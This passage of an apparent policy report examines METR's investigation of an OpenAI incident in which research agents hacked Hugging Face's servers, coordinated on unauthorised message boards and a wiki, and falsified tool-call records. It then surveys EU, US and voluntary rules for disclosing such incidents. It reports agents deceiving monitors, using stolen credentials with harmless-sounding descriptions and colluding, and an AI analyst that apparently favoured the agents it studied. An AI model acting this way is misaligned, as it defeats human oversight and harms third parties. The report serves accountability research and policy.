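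METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. This is roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, studying 30,000 of the runs in these experiments as closely would cost about $9 million.

### What falsified records do to the evidence

Agents had falsified records of their tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, so investigators can't rely on tool-call records alone to clear an agent or reconstruct what it did.

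The falsifications METR found were small tests, and preparing them left visible traces in the transcript, so an investigator can find the point after which an agent's recorded actions are doubtful. But the count of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed several cases that METR found in other ways.

The message board is an independent check on part of the record. METR matched 93 of the 100 sampled messages to a recorded tool call, so agents had probably not hidden much of their posting. But this check doesn't cover what they did elsewhere. For actions on Hugging Face's servers, comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's own log would give better evidence than the transcripts alone.

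METR could not rule out more serious tampering that left no trace, but considers it unlikely because it would expect to find some attempts between the crude tests and a perfect cover-up. This argument is reasonable for the period METR studied, but weaker for the following week, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems. An October entry in METR's *Updates* recommends treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

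### When the analyst is the same model as the suspects

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had to switch off Sol's hacking filters before METR could use it properly. The AI analysts produced well over 1,000 pages, and the investigators could check only part of this work.

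Some of the errors were ordinary, such as when one analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR worries more about the analysts' bias in favour of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, the second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

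METR did not notice Sol deliberately lying, but is not confident it would have caught a lie. Sol had knowingly helped other agents break the rules during the attack, and METR suggests that reading about this might have made Sol more likely to collude again.

These weaknesses matter less for findings that investigators can check directly, such as whether an agent posted a particular message. The finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by people depends much more on Sol's judgement of the agents' motives, and METR warns that its searches may have missed stronger examples. A model from another company could have reviewed a sample of the same transcripts. If OpenAI did not want the transcripts to leave its premises, it could have run an open-weight model there.

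### The dispute over independence

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and selected the transcripts. It could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited the report to 30 verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version contained more than 100, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR had the right to describe the scope and terms, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

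In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. This is nearly right, since the agreed period was longer but almost all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of METR's requests. METR's timeline gives part of the answer. OpenAI at first decided against supplying the broader data METR proposed, but later provided most of what METR asked for.

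Mills describes the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. Other critics say nobody should call it independent, because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to take part in the next investigation. They want outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash. The board has legal powers to obtain evidence, while METR could only request it.

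METR acknowledges part of the criticism. It writes that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this risk affected its decisions when drafting, editing and redacting. It still stands by its conclusions. METR also points out that OpenAI answered its questions openly, invited it back twice and shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. METR accepted no payment apart from the API credits.

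METR's factual findings seem fairly well protected against pressure from OpenAI. METR published its completeness checks, including the one that exposed the gaps in OpenAI's first selection. OpenAI's influence over the scope probably mattered more than its redactions, because the scope excluded some of the questions most embarrassing to the company, such as whether its safeguards and response had failed. Another risk is that a company will offer a limited investigation as a substitute for the underlying records. When US representative Casar asked OpenAI to release its logs, the company referred him to METR's report and several other documents, a response he called insufficient.

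METR's work with Anthropic shows why readers need to know both what a company may remove and what it does remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal, but readers still could not judge the missing evidence.

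### The access a full inquiry needs

In July, before its work at OpenAI began, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access these researchers would need. The table compares that access with what METR had at OpenAI.

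| Access | What it could help to establish | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Whether the agents would do the same again, or something worse | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | What happened, and which agents influenced others | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
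| Interviews with staff | How the company trained the models and collected its records | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training | None, because the cause was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Whether that training caused the behaviour | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI says that it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it leaves a serious gap in the investigation because no one can test what the model would do in slightly different conditions. A full inquiry would need a secure way to run the model again.

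OpenAI could test the explanation its researcher suggested with a training-data ablation, in which it trains one version of a model on tasks that reward agents for collaborating and another without those tasks. If only the first version joined unauthorised message boards, the collaborative training would be a likely cause. METR considers such experiments helpful for an especially thorough investigation.

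Anthropic has since agreed to some of this access for an investigation of incidents in which its own models reached the open internet during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

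Access to records from a longer period can reveal incidents that nobody knew about. Anthropic disclosed three of its incidents in July but did not discover a fourth, from January, until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search needed to find all four.

According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's list of the access investigators need is written for incidents in which one company holds the models and most of the records. If agents from three providers had shared a message board, investigators would need this access at all three, and the platform's logs to put the three sets of transcripts in chronological order.

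## What companies can be required or persuaded to disclose

METR saw OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI agreed to it, on terms that OpenAI largely set, and METR had no legal right to see them otherwise. Several laws and one voluntary agreement now require or encourage AI companies to disclose something about their models' behaviour, but nearly all of them deal with one company at a time. To find out whether two providers' agents were working together, a regulator would usually have to collect records from both and compare them itself.

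### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the broadest view. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. By default, this covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

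Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement. It also lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies signatories should consider when assessing a model's risks. But a company doesn't have to file an incident report about collusion that caused no serious harm.

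The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the requests concerned systemic risks and went to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Office can put the same question to every provider and compare answers across companies.

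Reporting has been uneven so far. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack and the wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Office must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, so other providers may never learn what happened.

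### Models that a company never releases

These rules may not cover the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, because the duty to report applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released this one. The agents in the attack ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

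The gap comes from three definitions in the Act, as Huxiu explains. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. Together, these definitions could exempt a dangerous model for as long as its developer keeps it in-house.

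Some lawyers think this reading is too generous to companies. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they never release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out arguments on both sides and considers the question open. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it also exempts research and testing before a release. A model that also writes a company's software or reviews its contracts would have trouble qualifying for the first exemption. The second arguably covers only models intended for the market, which would exclude any that a company never plans to release.

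The Commission's guidance offers two more arguments. The first is that using a model internally sometimes counts as placing it on the market, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Act's explanatory notes exclude a company's own model only if its internal use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A regulator might argue that a model affects people's rights when its agents break into another company's systems, at least if they reach personal data. However, the notes were probably written with ordinary office work in mind.

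The other argument concerns timing. The Commission counts a model's life from its main pre-training run, the long first stage of training, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). If OpenAI built the research model on the same run as a model it had already released, the two might count as one model. Otherwise, a company that retired a model after an incident in testing, as OpenAI did, might escape a duty to report the incident that would have applied if it had released the model.

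OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, whether or not the EU AI Act required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the European market, its involvement would have given the AI Office a much simpler reason to demand a report. An attack by research models alone would more directly test whether companies must report incidents involving models that aren't on the market.

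### Researchers' access to large platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers see data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers who want non-public data have been able to apply to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide it. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. Researchers at non-profit groups can also ask for data already public, in real time where technically possible.

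A researcher could use Article 40 to look for coordinated agents on several large social networks at once, since nothing limits a project to one platform. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The article doesn't give researchers access to an AI provider's transcripts just because the provider's agents used the platform. DSE wiki, where OpenAI's agents shared answers, was far too small for Article 40 to cover.

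### State laws in the United States

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, so the volunteers who found OpenAI's agents on public websites could have done so.

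California's SB 53 avoids part of the European gap. Pistillo notes that it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They must also send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Huxiu reports that California counts further training towards the law's compute threshold, and that an Illinois law goes beyond SB 53 by naming development as a trigger and requiring yearly outside audits.

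California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their tool-call records during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. California could argue that OpenAI had to report this, and OpenAI could reply that a few crude falsifications did not make a catastrophe more likely.

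New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Under its 2026 amendments, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The reports go to officials in both states. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* concludes that no legal mechanism forces AI companies to disclose autonomous hacks. That claim is too strong given California's law, but it is nearly true of disclosure to the public.

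State prosecutors can demand more once they suspect a violation. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web. A subpoena can require a company to hand over transcripts and internal emails, but prosecutors have to know there is something to investigate.

### The White House accord

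On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from accessing systems in unintended ways
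- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no new legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

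In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by the January date, in the White House's words (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December hiring deadline by signing a contract.

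The accord also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it is asked to review. An auditor might also agree to a narrow scope, and readers could mistake a clean report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the company and state what they excluded. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but both of her examples would be problems whoever did the audit.

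The table compares what each instrument offers someone looking for collective behaviour.

| Instrument | Who may see what | When | Reach across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office: incident reports, answers to its questions and its own tests of models | Two to 15 days after a company learns of a serious incident; questions at any time | Possible, if the Office compares providers |
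| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers: non-public platform data; a wider group: public data | After approval for non-public data | Across very large platforms, but not AI providers |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services: incident reports and summaries of internal risks | 15 days or 24 hours; summaries usually every three months | Possible, if officials compare reports |
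| New York's RAISE Act | A state office: incident reports | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Possible, if officials compare reports |
| White House accord | Each company's auditor and board committee: whether controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for findings | None required |

### Three cases

Suppose a group of unreleased research agents starts using a company's package server as a message board, as OpenAI's did in May 2026, and has not yet harmed anyone. The AI Office would receive no report, because there has been no serious incident and the model might not be covered. California might receive a summary of the company's internal risks. The company would mention the message board only if the people writing the summary knew about it, and at OpenAI even the leaders of detection and response did not know.

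An outside auditor under the accord would have the best chance of finding the board, because the accord covers training as well as deployment. The auditor would need to see the server's logs or a broad sample of transcripts, since checking only that a monitoring policy existed would miss the board. Periodic tests could also come too late. Desai describes a new service for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter, but OpenAI's agents built their second message board and attacked another company within a week.

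Suppose deployed agents from two providers coordinate on a third company's wiki. If the agents only exchange answers, neither provider has a serious incident to report. If they cause serious harm, each provider that recognises its own model's part must report it. The AI Office could then ask both for records covering the same hours. It could ask earlier if an outside researcher alerted it, but it would have to know which providers to ask. The accord's auditors would help little here because each works for one company. Even if both companies hired the same firm, its contracts would probably stop it from combining their records.

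The wiki's owner could voluntarily publish its logs, as far as privacy law allows. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a wider "many hands" problem, in which several companies build and run an agent and none has complete information. They also argue that occasional oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to intervene while agents are acting.

The AI laws offer almost no way to get information about pricing agents that raise prices together. Overcharging for servers is unlikely to count as a serious incident. Most of the AI Act's other duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and setting server prices isn't one of them. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A researcher could try to use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to study prices on a very large marketplace, arguing that collusion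 threatens consumer protection, but a regulator might not accept this as a systemic risk.

Competition authorities have much stronger powers. The European Commission can order the suppliers, the marketplace and the AI providers to hand over records, and it can inspect their offices. It can also open an inquiry into a whole sector when rigid prices suggest that competition isn't working, even if it doesn't suspect any particular company. So the Commission could obtain the sales data that a regret audit needs, along with any reasoning text that the providers had kept. Punishing anyone would be harder, because EU and US law prohibit agreements between competitors, and tacit collusion doesn't necessarily involve one.

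### Legal limits on sharing

Competition law also restricts the exchange of records between rivals. The Commission treats an exchange of future pricing plans between competitors as a serious violation in itself, because it can help them fix prices. In the server marketplace, the twenty suppliers might want to compare prices, costs and strategies to find out whether their agents were colluding, but this is the information they are least free to exchange. Passing it through the marketplace would not necessarily help, since a platform can be the centre of a cartel.

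Counts of how often agents visited a wiki are far less risky, because they reveal little about what a provider will charge or build. Old or aggregated data are also safer than current data about a single company. In 2023, US agencies withdrew statements that described when some exchanges of old, aggregated data would be safe, so companies now have to judge each exchange on its facts. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a voluntary agreement can't exempt them from antitrust law.

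An agent's transcript may contain a customer's emails, medical details or home address, along with information about people who never used the agent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to share such data, must share no more than the purpose requires, and normally has to tell the people concerned. Preventing fraud or an attack can justify sharing. It would be much harder to justify keeping a permanent pool of complete transcripts in case someone later finds a use for it.

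Replacing names with codes helps, but the legal effect depends on who holds the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them. The company that sent the data and kept the key must still treat them as personal. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that carry messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages without consent. It allows them to give private organisations other records, such as account names and times. How far the Act applies to conversations with an AI agent is unsettled.

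Contracts can be stricter than either law. A bank that uses an agent to review loans may have a contract that forbids the provider from storing any data or from showing its records to anyone. A provider that joined an exchange would have to exclude such customers from it or renegotiate their contracts.

Companies also have reason to protect trade secrets. Information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A provider that gave rivals its agents' reasoning without a confidentiality agreement could lose trade secret protection for it. A confidential report to a regulator carries less risk. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they are required to publish, but they must describe what they removed and why.

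### Which safe harbours exist

Companies already have legal protection from some of these risks. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack for defensive purposes. It would probably cover the credentials and hostname that connected OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's, but it would be a poor fit for ordinary records of agents visiting a wiki. The law is also temporary, having lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 and returned through short extensions, so companies can't easily build a lasting information exchange on it.

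Competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. A supplier that found its agent agreeing prices with rivals' agents would therefore have a strong reason to report it quickly. The offer gives companies less reason to report tacit collusion, because they may not have broken any law.

Other protections cover individuals. California bars developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and US trade secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government. Signatories to the EU code of practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith and follow rules on safety and privacy. The promise doesn't clearly protect volunteers who collect agents' posts from other companies' websites.

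A specific exemption for AI companies that pool routine agent records is still only an idea. In 2023, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on how AI companies could coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The Linux Foundation's confidential exchange for incidents and near misses is also still a proposal, and joining it would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits.

### Why a company might stay silent

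A company that discloses an incident bears most of the cost, while its competitors share the benefit. Suppose a report would cost a provider \$20 million in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time, and its lesson would save each of five providers, including the one that reports, \$10 million. The five would save \$50 million in total, but the reporting company would end up \$10 million worse off.

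A fine for concealment could change the decision. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the incident will come out anyway, leaving the company with the same \$10 million loss plus a fine $F$. It does better to report if

$$0.25\,(10+F)>10$$

so the fine must exceed \$30 million. California's maximum is \$1 million per violation. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of \$10 billion would be \$300 million, which is more than enough if the incident clearly falls under the Act. Confidential reporting could also work. If it cut the cost of a report to \$8 million and the regulator passed the lesson on without naming the company, the provider would gain \$2 million by reporting.

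Real companies care about more than these sums, and OpenAI published much more about the Hugging Face attack than any law clearly required. But its experience may not encourage others to do the same. Alabama's subpoena arrived around the time OpenAI published its report. When Reuters revealed the wiki episode, OpenAI had to defend its silence as well as its agents' behaviour. It told Gizmodo that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication.

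A provider that scans every transcript will find more misconduct than one that scans none, so published incident counts could make the more thorough company look worse. Reports would be easier to compare if companies also disclosed how many runs they had searched and how.

### How much access should be compulsory

The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, which show what engineers asked and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a company's account without its permission. The wiki episode supports making disclosure mandatory, since the public learned of it from volunteers and journalists.

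Companies have good reasons to resist publication. Complete traces from a hacking test could teach attackers how to repeat the attack. They could also expose customers' data, the design of future tests and the methods a company used to train its model. A duty to report every odd action would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases, and companies might run demanding tests less often if each failure became public.

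Most of these objections are much weaker when the records go to a regulator or appointed investigator who must keep them confidential. A sensible law could require companies to preserve records after an incident and give investigators access to complete transcripts, and could provide for findings to be published without the dangerous details. It would also need to cover unreleased models and allow investigators to compare records from several companies. Confidential access would still carry the risks of any central repository.

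A legal right to the records would be of limited use without people who could analyse them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments already struggle to provide the technical expertise and money needed to oversee agents. METR's searches were expensive even for one company's transcripts, and a regulator investigating three providers at once would need at least comparable resources.
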